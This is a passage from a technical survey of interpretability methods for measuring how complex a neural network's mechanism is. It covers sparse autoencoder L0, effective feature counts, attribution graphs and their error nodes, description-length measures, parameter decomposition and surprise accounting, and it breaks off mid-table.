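The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested L0 indirectly, by measuring the average similarity between dictionary directions. Mixed features tend to resemble each other, and in the artificial data this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks that use only a few features at a time. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would make them too sparse.

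The estimate of 200 is much less certain than the 11 in the artificial data. For one Gemma layer, similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the test for ruling out bad values, not for finding the best one. In another layer, similarity was lowest at about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs but at 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Other tests can point to much lower values. Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter features at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, although they warn against treating these values as optimal. The artificial data has a correct L0 because the researchers chose its features, but a language model has one only if it has a definite set of features, which the Einstein example gives reason to doubt.

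### Counting the features that recur in a task

Another approach is to count only the features that are active throughout a task. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* for four tasks in which Gemma-2-2B has to apply an operation to whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. They call the features involved pointer-like, unlike value-like features, which are tied to fixed information such as Paris being in France.

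They kept the features that were active at the final token of at least 90 percent of the prompts, with a similar requirement within groups of related prompts. They applied this rule to three SAEs for the same layer, each with about 65,000 entries. One was a Matryoshka SAE, a BatchTopK variant with nested dictionaries of increasing size. The table shows how many features passed and, in brackets, the model's accuracy after ablating them. Accuracy was 100 percent before ablation because the researchers used only prompts that the model got right.

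| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word after a repeated phrase | 5 (96%) | 5 (65%) | 4 (64%) |
| Give the label that the prompt assigns to certain words | 25 (77%) | 9 (18%) | 14 (20%) |
| Translate a word, following examples | 27 (90%) | 14 (73%) | 16 (66%) |
| Apply a rule about made-up categories | 78 (71%) | 22 (47%) | 20 (18%) |

For the rule task, the number of features ranges from 20 with a Matryoshka autoencoder to 78 with a ReLU autoencoder, although the network and the prompts are the same. Hoang and colleagues warn that raw counts are hard to compare because activation patterns and sparsity differ between architectures. Ablating the 78 ReLU features also did much less damage than ablating the 20 Matryoshka features, so the larger set isn't more important to the model.

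The tasks come in the same order for all three SAEs, much as every search method found a larger circuit for the docstring task than for IOI. But this order may partly reflect how the prompts end. Translation and rule prompts always end with a colon, while copying and labelling prompts end with various ordinary words. A feature that responds to a final colon could therefore pass the 90 percent rule for the translation and rule tasks but not for the other two. Such features can't be the whole explanation, because ablating equally active features chosen at random did less damage in every case.

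Hoang and colleagues also selected between 2,828 and 12,900 value-like features for the country a city is in. They used a different selection method here, searching for features that could transfer one city's country to another city, so the larger counts don't show that recalling a country takes a more complex mechanism than applying a rule.

### Weighting features by their activation

All of these counts treat a barely active feature the same as a dominant one. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight each feature by its share of the total activation. Let pᵢ be the activation of feature i, summed over a sample of inputs and divided by the summed activation of all features. The effective feature count is

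F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the Shannon entropy of the shares, and F is the number of equally active features that would have the same entropy. Here is the calculation for two sets of four features:

| Shares of activation | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 4 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.940 | 2.56 |

A plain count gives four in both cases. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in a habitat. They also use 1/Σpᵢ², which gives more weight to common species. It would give 1.92 for the uneven set, so the result also depends on which weighting the analyst chooses.

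F also differs from L0 because it covers a whole sample of inputs. If four inputs each activate a different feature equally strongly, the average L0 is 1 but F is 4. F therefore measures the variety of features a layer uses across the sample, not how many it uses at once.

Bereska and colleagues tested F on 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into five neurons. The values from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. They also checked whether F keeps growing as the dictionary gets larger. In a small network trained on parity problems, F levelled off when λ was at least 0.1 but kept growing at 0.01, because the SAE continued to split features. In one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 SAE features were active somewhere in the sample, but F was 5,600 (a figure in the same paper shows 10,000).

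F was about 12 in transformers that reverse short sequences and about 10 in those that sort them, and compressing the networks to fewer dimensions than their F reduced performance. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered F by up to half. Training image classifiers to resist deliberately misleading inputs could double F with two classes but cut it by up to 60 percent with ten.

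The experiment most relevant to simplicity concerns grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Bereska and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 53, and F dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. Throughout training, F had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity based on the network's loss and not on its features. We would expect both results if F tracked the complexity of the learned solution, but they come from one small network.

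Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks under identical SAE settings, not as an absolute count of features. Changing the settings shifts all the measurements, and an SAE can split features or add ones that play no part in the computation. They compare F to the size of the alphabet a layer uses to pass on information, which differs from the number of separate computations the layer performs.

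### Does complex text need more features?

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, designed an SAE on the assumption that it does. They had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rate the complexity of passages from 0 to 10, based on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts the rating from a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's activation at the last token. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings in Pythia-70M and 0.79 in Gemma-2-2B. The SAE converts the predicted complexity c into a number of features:

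k = 20 + 300 × g(c)

Here g(c) is between 0 and 1 and rises with c. Among the published examples, a passage rated 1.2 received 95 features and one rated 9.6 received 294.

The count rises with complexity because of the formula. The probe shows that the network's activations contain information about how complex a passage is, but it doesn't show that complex passages take more features to represent. A network could mark a passage as difficult using a single feature.

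The reconstruction results are better evidence. At equal sparsity, the adaptive SAE reconstructed activations more accurately than seven other kinds of SAE. This fits the assumption, but other parts of the design could be responsible, because none of the seven was the same SAE with shuffled complexity scores or with larger allowances for simple passages. Yao and colleagues also show a physics passage, rated 9.1 for complexity, that activated only 242 features although its allowance was 298.

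For a direct test without the formula, researchers could find the smallest number of features that keeps each passage's reconstruction error below a fixed limit, then check whether that number rises with the complexity rating.

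## Attribution graphs and what they leave unexplained

An attribution graph combines active feature counts with circuits. It starts from all the features active on one prompt and keeps those that influence the next word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) for a small 18-layer model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The number of nodes is an imperfect measure of how much computation went into choosing a word, because some nodes represent computation that the method couldn't break into parts, and the total depends heavily on how much of the graph the analyst prunes.

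### Building the graph

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP block. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer, but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The estimated output of the third MLP block, for example, is

ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

where a₁ lists the activations of the layer 1 features and the matrix W₁₃ turns them into a contribution to layer 3. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 percent.

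The transcoder then replaces the MLP blocks. The resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the 18-layer model on about half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model. At every layer and token, they add back the vector that the transcoder missed, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values in the original model. The corrected model then matches the original's output exactly on that prompt.

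The graph has a node for each active feature, each input token and each likely next token, and an error node for each correction vector. Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one node on another linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is a fixed weight for that prompt. If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.5, s adds 1 to the input of t. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it is active.

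The last step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute size of every edge and divides it by the total entering the same node, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A is now the matrix of shares, the influence between every pair of nodes is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

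The algorithm keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for 80 percent of the total influence on the output. It then keeps the edges that account for 98 percent of the influence in the remaining graph.

With about 100 active features per token, the graph for a ten-token prompt has roughly 1,000 features before pruning, and even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges. Pruning with the default settings typically cuts nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500.

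### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of the graph's influence comes from sources other than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score finds the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. In a pruned graph, removed nodes count as errors.

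In an invented graph, suppose the output gets 60 percent of its input from feature F, 20 percent from feature G and 20 percent from an error node. F gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node, while G gets all of its input from a token. The scores are

replacement = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.72

Completeness is more lenient than replacement because it counts the output's input from F as fully explained, even though half of F's own input is unexplained. The two scores can differ greatly. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with a set of ordinary transcoders that had the same total number of features. Completeness was 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the ordinary ones, but replacement was 0.61 and 0.37.

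A good attribution graph has a completeness score near 1, and computing that score involves no ablation. The subject–verb agreement experiments use an unrelated circuit metric that is also called completeness, on which a good circuit scores near 0.

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", at four thresholds. The model has to finish the acronym with "SG".

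| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

The number of nodes varies ninefold even though the model, prompt and dictionary stay the same. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary choices that balance preserving important paths against keeping the graph readable. This is reasonable for a diagram, but it means that a count of 55 nodes measures the mechanism no better than a count of 137.

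### How many parts does it take to get from Dallas to Austin?

To complete the well-known example prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, analysed this prompt in Gemma-2-2B with a public cross-layer transcoder. They first filtered the features by influence, which left 1,182. They then measured how each feature responded to a few related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and grouped features that responded to the same concept. This placed 458 features in eight groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". A human analyst had earlier explained the same prompt with 21 features in five groups.

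Arora and colleagues traced a similar question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using MLP neurons, the units that gave small circuits for grammar. They kept every neuron whose attribution score was at least 0.5 percent of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 that they excluded by hand. From the resulting 257 neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted those into six groups.

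| Model and selection | Units | Groups | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, first cut by influence | 1,182 features | – | – | – |
| Gemma, grouped automatically | 458 features | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, picked by hand | 21 features | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama, traced automatically | 257 neurons | – | – | – |
| Llama, picked by hand | 23 neurons | 6 | – | – |

The hand-picked explanations are almost the same size, at 21 features and 23 neurons, although the models and units differ. The two models might solve the problem in a similar way, since the groups also have similar meanings. But people chose both sets to be readable, and about 20 parts fit conveniently in a diagram.

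Causal tests don't show which of these sizes is correct. Birardi and Paulo took questions about 49 other states, suppressed the features for the original state and amplified the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched its answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 states when they used their automatic groups for the Dallas side, and for 38 when they used the much smaller hand-picked groups. Amplifying the most influential features regardless of meaning worked for only 6, and random features never worked. A few well-chosen features are therefore enough to redirect an answer, but this doesn't show that they are enough to produce it. Hand-picked groups can also fail such a test. When Arora and colleagues scaled the activations of each group of neurons in turn, every group could change the model's top answer except "state", which contains 6 of the 23 neurons.

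The neuron version has a clear advantage in that it needs no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues reported that transcoder features gave better graphs than neurons, but they chose the neurons by a simple activation threshold. Arora and colleagues object that a fair comparison would apply the same tracing method to both neurons and features.

### Computation that has no node

An attribution graph of any size leaves out some of the model's computation. The method freezes the attention patterns, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't explain how the model found the word that had followed "Aunt" before. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as essentially useless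 in many such cases. A node count would also make the task look simple, because the difficult part is in the attention patterns.

Attribution graphs also have no nodes for inactive features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer a question. This suppression is part of why the model answers, but the suppressed features don't appear in the graph.

Cross-layer features also reduce the count by replacing chains of similar features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders contains a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen activate similar features in later layers. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, and counting a repeated signal once is arguably fair. However, the longer graph also shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark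 reinforcing each other, which the shorter one hides. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter graph has fewer features partly because it describes a different mechanism from the model's.

### An error node counts as one

An error node can hold a vector with thousands of nonzero entries, and it has no incoming edges, so the computation that produced the vector is missing from the graph.

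Before pruning, a transcoder with no features would give the smallest attribution graph, even though it is the worst possible dictionary. Its error nodes would carry the entire output of every MLP block, so the corrected model would still match the original exactly. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP blocks, so a ten-token prompt would give at most 170 error nodes. On the same prompt, the largest real transcoder would have about 880 active features in addition to its error nodes.

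Real dictionaries have a milder version of the problem. For Haiku, larger transcoders had more active features unless Ameisen and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty to compensate, so with a fixed penalty, a smaller and less accurate dictionary gives a lower count. In the 18-layer model, the error fell as the dictionary grew, but the number of active features stayed roughly constant, much as with the larger GPT-2 Small SAEs in the previous section.

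The error also varies between prompts, which makes it harder to compare behaviours. In one example, Haiku refuses a request, written in scrambled text, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, probably because the transcoder was trained on little text like it. A prompt like this can have few active features because the dictionary lacks the right ones, even if the model is doing a lot of computation.

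Comparing graphs at the same replacement score would remove some of this bias. But the score measures how much the errors influence the output, not how many parts it would take to explain them. A measure based on description length could include the bits needed to specify each error vector.

### How much of the error can be predicted?

Leaving the errors out of the count would matter less if they were random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether they are, using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error vector from the activation it was trying to reconstruct, then tested the map on new activations. The map could not have predicted independent noise, but it predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. A similar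 fit predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variance in their squared length.

The predictable part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size even when the dictionary was many times larger, as long as the number of active features was the same. In other layers, where the evidence is thinner, it fell somewhat. Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part includes features the SAE hasn't learned yet, while much of the unpredictable part isn't a sum of features. If so, larger dictionaries would turn some of the error into countable features, but never all of it.

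They tested the idea by training new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the other part's SAE, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are modest. Adding either part back to the original SAE's output improved next-word prediction roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both parts matter to the model.

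Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. This is a problem for comparing prompts, because if one prompt has large errors and another has small ones, a bigger dictionary will probably reduce both but leave more unexplained in the first. A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 percent. Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10 percent of the error using SAEs from earlier parts of the network, which suggests that error nodes could have some incoming edges.

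### Simplifying a graph can reverse a ranking

Counts can rank mechanisms in different orders at different stages of the analysis, which makes them less useful for comparing mechanisms. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) provides an example from FLUX.1 schnell, a model that generates images from text prompts. The layers studied process text and image patches in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the activation of one feature, in either the image stream (51 graphs) or the text stream (35 graphs). The table shows the graphs' median sizes.

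| Stage | Nodes, image | Nodes, text | Edges, image | Edges, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw graph | 10,356 | 4,092 | 1,442,714 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging positions | 900 | 1,010 | 272,805 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 493 | 16,297 | 61,240 |

At first, the graphs for image features have two and a half times as many nodes as those for text features. By the end, the text feature graphs have about 60 percent more nodes and nearly four times as many edges.

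The order changes when Mazur and colleagues merge nodes that represent the same thing at different positions. The image stream has 1,024 positions and the text stream has 512, and the raw graph can have separate input and error nodes at each. Merging these input and error nodes accounts for most of the reduction. The raw graphs for image features are therefore large more because they cover many positions than because they contain many different features.

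The similar sizes after merging are partly an effect of the algorithm. To save computation, it traces the inputs of at most 1,000 features per graph and folds the rest into error nodes, so most merged graphs have close to 1,000 nodes. In a separate test on 30 graphs, raising this limit from 500 to 1,500 increased the average pruned size from 317 nodes to 652. The larger graphs were only slightly better at predicting the effects of ablations in the original model, with the rank correlation rising from 0.66 to 0.69.

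Pruning then widens the gap. It keeps the nodes that carry 80 percent of the influence in each stream, and Mazur and colleagues explain that influence in the image stream is concentrated in fewer features. The wider gap therefore reflects a real difference between the streams, but one in how unevenly influence is spread. The smaller image graphs also left more unexplained. The edges into the target feature should add up to its actual input, apart from a constant, but after pruning the average discrepancy was 12.4 percent for image features and 9.1 percent for text features.

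### Predicting mistakes from graph statistics

Despite these problems, a graph's statistics contain information about what the model is doing. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used them to detect mistakes in step-by-step solutions by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They replaced the model's MLP blocks with ordinary transcoders, built a graph at the end of each reasoning step and pruned it to 80 percent of the influence. They then computed statistics for each graph, including the number of nodes, the influence of the error nodes, the strength of the feature activations, edge density and path lengths. A classifier used these to predict whether the step was wrong.

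Each score below is the percent chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50. The other methods used the model's output probabilities or its internal activations.

| Task | Wrong steps | Graph statistics | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 |
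| Grade-school word problems | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 |

On arithmetic, the method flagged 37 percent of the correct steps when set to catch 95 percent of the wrong ones, while the best other method flagged 63 percent.

It is unclear how much the counts contribute, because they are spread across three groups of statistics and no test removed all of them. Removing the group that includes the node counts lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5 to 89.6, but that group also includes the probability of the model's top answer and the entropy of its output. Removing the group on influence and activation strength, which includes the number of active features in each layer, lowered the score to 88.3. Removing the group on graph structure, which includes the number of edges, lowered it to 90.9. The classifier doesn't depend on the total node count, but these tests can't show how well counts would do alone.

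The total number of active features before pruning may mainly measure the length of the text. The transcoders keep the 128 strongest features at every layer and token, so doubling the text roughly doubles the total. The model also makes more mistakes on longer problems. It solved 95 percent of arithmetic expressions with three operators, but only 53 percent of those with ten. Length can't explain the whole result, because the classifier kept its lead among expressions with the same number of operators. Still, a difference in total active features between right and wrong steps is weak evidence of a difference in complexity unless the texts are equally long.

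The signs of a mistake also vary between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on word problems, and one trained on word problems scored 45.8 on Boolean expressions, slightly worse than guessing. If wrong steps had consistently larger or consistently smaller graphs across tasks, the classifiers should have transferred better.

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent pattern when Llama-3 8B answered questions using retrieved documents. They merged all the features at each token and compared 500 correct with 500 incorrect answers on each of three benchmarks. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and less of the influence passed through a single node. Incorrect answers therefore had simpler graphs by these measures of structure, though Guo and colleagues did not use node count as a metric.

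The identity of a feature can be more useful than any of these statistics. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the result by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and got the right answer, 147.

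## Measuring an explanation in bits, errors included

An attribution graph counts an error node as one part, however much the transcoder missed, because features and errors have no common unit. The main proposed repair is to measure both in bits. Imagine sending a colleague everything needed to rebuild a network's activations. The message has to state which features are active, how strongly, which direction each feature stands for, and what correction to add at the end:

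total bits = active features + their values + dictionary + residual

This measure applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which minimises the length of a hypothesis plus the length of the data given that hypothesis. Marty and colleagues used the same total to predict what a network learns. Here the data are the network's activations or outputs, and the hypothesis is the analyst's explanation of them. An explanation can't look simple by leaving things out, because whatever it omits adds to the length of the data given the explanation.

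### Two dictionaries compared

Suppose k of a dictionary's N features are active. There are (N choose k) sets of that size, so specifying one takes log₂(N choose k) bits. A simpler code lists the features one at a time, using log₂ N bits for each. This takes k log₂ N bits in total, which is more when k > 1 because the code also records an unnecessary order.

Suppose two dictionaries describe the same 2,048-dimensional activation vector. The first uses 50 of its 16,384 features, and the second uses 20 of its 1,048,576. Identifying each feature used takes 14 bits in the first and 20 in the second, and recording its value takes another 8 bits in both.

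| | Dictionary one | Dictionary two |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the active features | 50 × 14 = 700 | 20 × 20 = 400 |
| Their values | 50 × 8 = 400 | 20 × 8 = 160 |
| Total without errors | 1,100 | 560 |
| Extra bits for the larger residual | 0 | 599 |
| Total with the extra bits | 1,100 | 1,159 |

Without errors, dictionary two gives the simpler description by a wide margin. But suppose it leaves 1.5 times as much residual variance in every dimension. To send the residual, one rounds each number to a multiple of some small step Δ. If the numbers follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the best code needs about

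½ log₂(2πeσ²/Δ²)

bits for each. With the same Δ for both dictionaries, everything cancels in the difference except the ratio of the variances. Dictionary two therefore needs ½ log₂ 1.5 = 0.292 more bits per dimension, or 599 over all 2,048, and its description becomes the longer one. The ranking changes once the variance ratio passes 1.44.

The example assumes that the residual is normally distributed and independent across dimensions, that the receiver knows its variance, and that Δ is small compared with σ. It also assumes that 8 bits per value is precise enough for both dictionaries, and that the receiver already has both dictionaries, so the bits needed to send them aren't counted. The last assumption favors dictionary two the most, since it has 64 times as many entries.

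### Choosing an autoencoder by its description length

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies this idea to choosing SAEs and calls the result an MDL-SAE. It bounds the bits per token using the simpler code above, L0 × (B + log₂ D), where D is the number of dictionary entries and B is the number of bits per value. At 7 bits per value, a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 entries and 65 active features needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 raw activations takes 5,376 bits.

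The other extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text, so that exactly one feature is active for any text. By active feature count, this lookup table is the simplest dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that it needs 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006, but by either figure it needs more bits than the SAE.

The SAE's 1,405 bits don't include its errors, which account for 7 percent of the variance. If the variance is spread evenly over the dimensions and a Gaussian code needs 7 bits for each raw activation, sending the residual to the same precision takes about 3,900 more bits, for a total of about 5,310. That is only about 1 percent fewer bits than sending the activations themselves.

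Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the lossy SAE, and their procedure for choosing between SAEs holds the error fixed instead of counting it in bits. They set a tolerance, train SAEs of different widths and sparsities that meet it, round the feature values as coarsely as it allows, and choose the SAE with the shortest description. This again measures size at a tolerance, in bits instead of components, so a different tolerance could still change which SAE is chosen.

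The procedure needed about 5 bits per value on images of handwritten digits. Narrow dictionaries with many active features described each digit through small fragments and used most of their bits for values. Very wide dictionaries had features resembling whole digits and needed more bits to identify which ones were active. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes and could be reused in several digits.

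Bits and active feature counts can also rank ways of organising a dictionary differently. Suppose that 20 percent of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. An ordinary SAE might have one feature for birds and another for other animals, so at most one is active and the average count is 0.2. A hierarchical code has a feature for animals and sends the bird feature only when the animal feature is active. Its average count rises to 0.3, but it needs 0.92 bits per input instead of 0.94, because it uses no bits to rule out birds when there is no animal. Similarly, feature splitting reduces description length only when the combined feature occurs often enough to justify its own entry.

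### Decomposing the weights

SAEs describe what a network represents, but a mechanism is a computation, which the network's weights determine. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits up the weights. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for C simple components that add up to the network's weights, such that the network needs only a few of them to process each input.

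They measure a component's simplicity by its rank, the number of rank-one matrices needed to build it. A rank-one matrix reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. The idealised cost of an input x is

bits(x) = sum over the components used of (log₂ C + α × rank)

The first term names the component. The second is α bits for each rank-one piece.

This description length determines when two pieces belong to one component. With C = 1,024 and α = 8, a rank-one component takes 18 bits each time the network uses it. Two used together take 36 bits if separate and 26 if merged. The merged component takes 26 bits even when the network needs only one piece, so merging saves bits only if the network needs both in more than 44 percent of the cases where it needs either. In general the threshold is α/(α + log₂ C), ignoring the small change in C, so α = 30 raises it to 75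 percent. At α = 0 everything merges back into the original network, and as α grows without limit every component becomes rank one. Braun and colleagues describe α as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. The number of components therefore depends on the choice of α, and the method handles errors through separate penalties that aren't in bits.

APD recovered the known mechanisms of three kinds of toy model, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. But every component was as large as the whole network, and the result was sensitive to the number of components allowed per input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems. Its method splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and trains a second network to predict how far each one can be ablated on a given input. During training, the method scales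 down the subcomponents predicted to be unneeded, using random amounts, and checks that the output stays the same.

Random ablations rarely produce the worst case, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of ablations. A subcomponent counts as unneeded only if removing it wholly or partly, in any combination with other unneeded ones, preserves the output. This is stricter than the usual test of a circuit, which switches off everything outside the circuit at once. In the six-node XOR network from the first section, the one-node circuit passes the usual test only because the other nodes cancel in pairs. Under the stricter rule, those nodes count as needed.

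In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method kept about 10,000 of 38,912 available subcomponents in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token position. In a separate test, the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of features in use in transcoders grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that decomposing weights can remove one of the arbitrary choices behind feature counts, at least in a small model.

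The figure of 205 still depends on how strong the adversary is. After 20 steps of search for a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40.2. Some supposedly unneeded subcomponents can therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary could exploit small amounts of interference that the network normally tolerates. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough. They want to measure the description length of the computation, and they call the description length of the weights used on an input only a proxy for it. They also say the field lacks a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

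### Proof length and surprise

Another approach measures how long an argument for a claim about the network's behaviour has to be. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers and wrote formal proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, summarises the result in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Checking every input gives the tightest bound but the longest proof. The shortest proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0 percent. Proofs that use the network's structure lie in between, and a better understanding of the network gives a tighter bound for the same proof length.

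An advantage of proof length as a measure is that a proof must account for the unexplained part of the network. Every interaction left unanalysed requires a worst-case assumption, which loosens the bound. ARC considers this requirement too strict for large networks, where most such interactions are incidental but nobody can prove that they are. The method also produces a curve of proof length against the tightness of the bound, but doesn't determine how much added tightness justifies an extra line of proof.

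ARC's alternative, surprise accounting, puts both quantities in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

An explanation is surprising to the extent that it relies on coincidences, such as two gates happening to have matching types. ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates, feed a final OR gate, and the output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

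| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so knowing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits per output. The full pattern is that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other, so one input to the OR gate is always TRUE and the gate always outputs TRUE.

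The circuit has the same 15 AND and OR gates in every row, so a component count can't reflect any of this progress. The 23-bit total measures how much had to coincide for this particular circuit to behave this way. It is not the description length of the function, since "always TRUE" is much shorter. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a trained network, this comparison would connect the measure directly to what training had to achieve.

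Nobody has yet computed such a total for a language model. According to a talk on *Low probability estimation*, the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks, including MLPs with random weights. They conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate some quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

### Separating structure from the interpreter

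An explanation can be short and still hard to understand. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, therefore divide compositional description length into two terms. The structural term covers the wiring diagram and the contents of each part. The interpreter's term covers relating those parts to concepts a person has. They prove that the sum is an upper bound on the length of the explanation's shortest version.

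The table gives the number of bits needed to describe the structure of an invented classifier that turns 64 input features into scores for two animals and two colours. Each parameter counts as 8 bits and each box or wire in the diagram as 16, except in the last column, where each box or wire counts as 80.

| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits | Bits at 80 per box or wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
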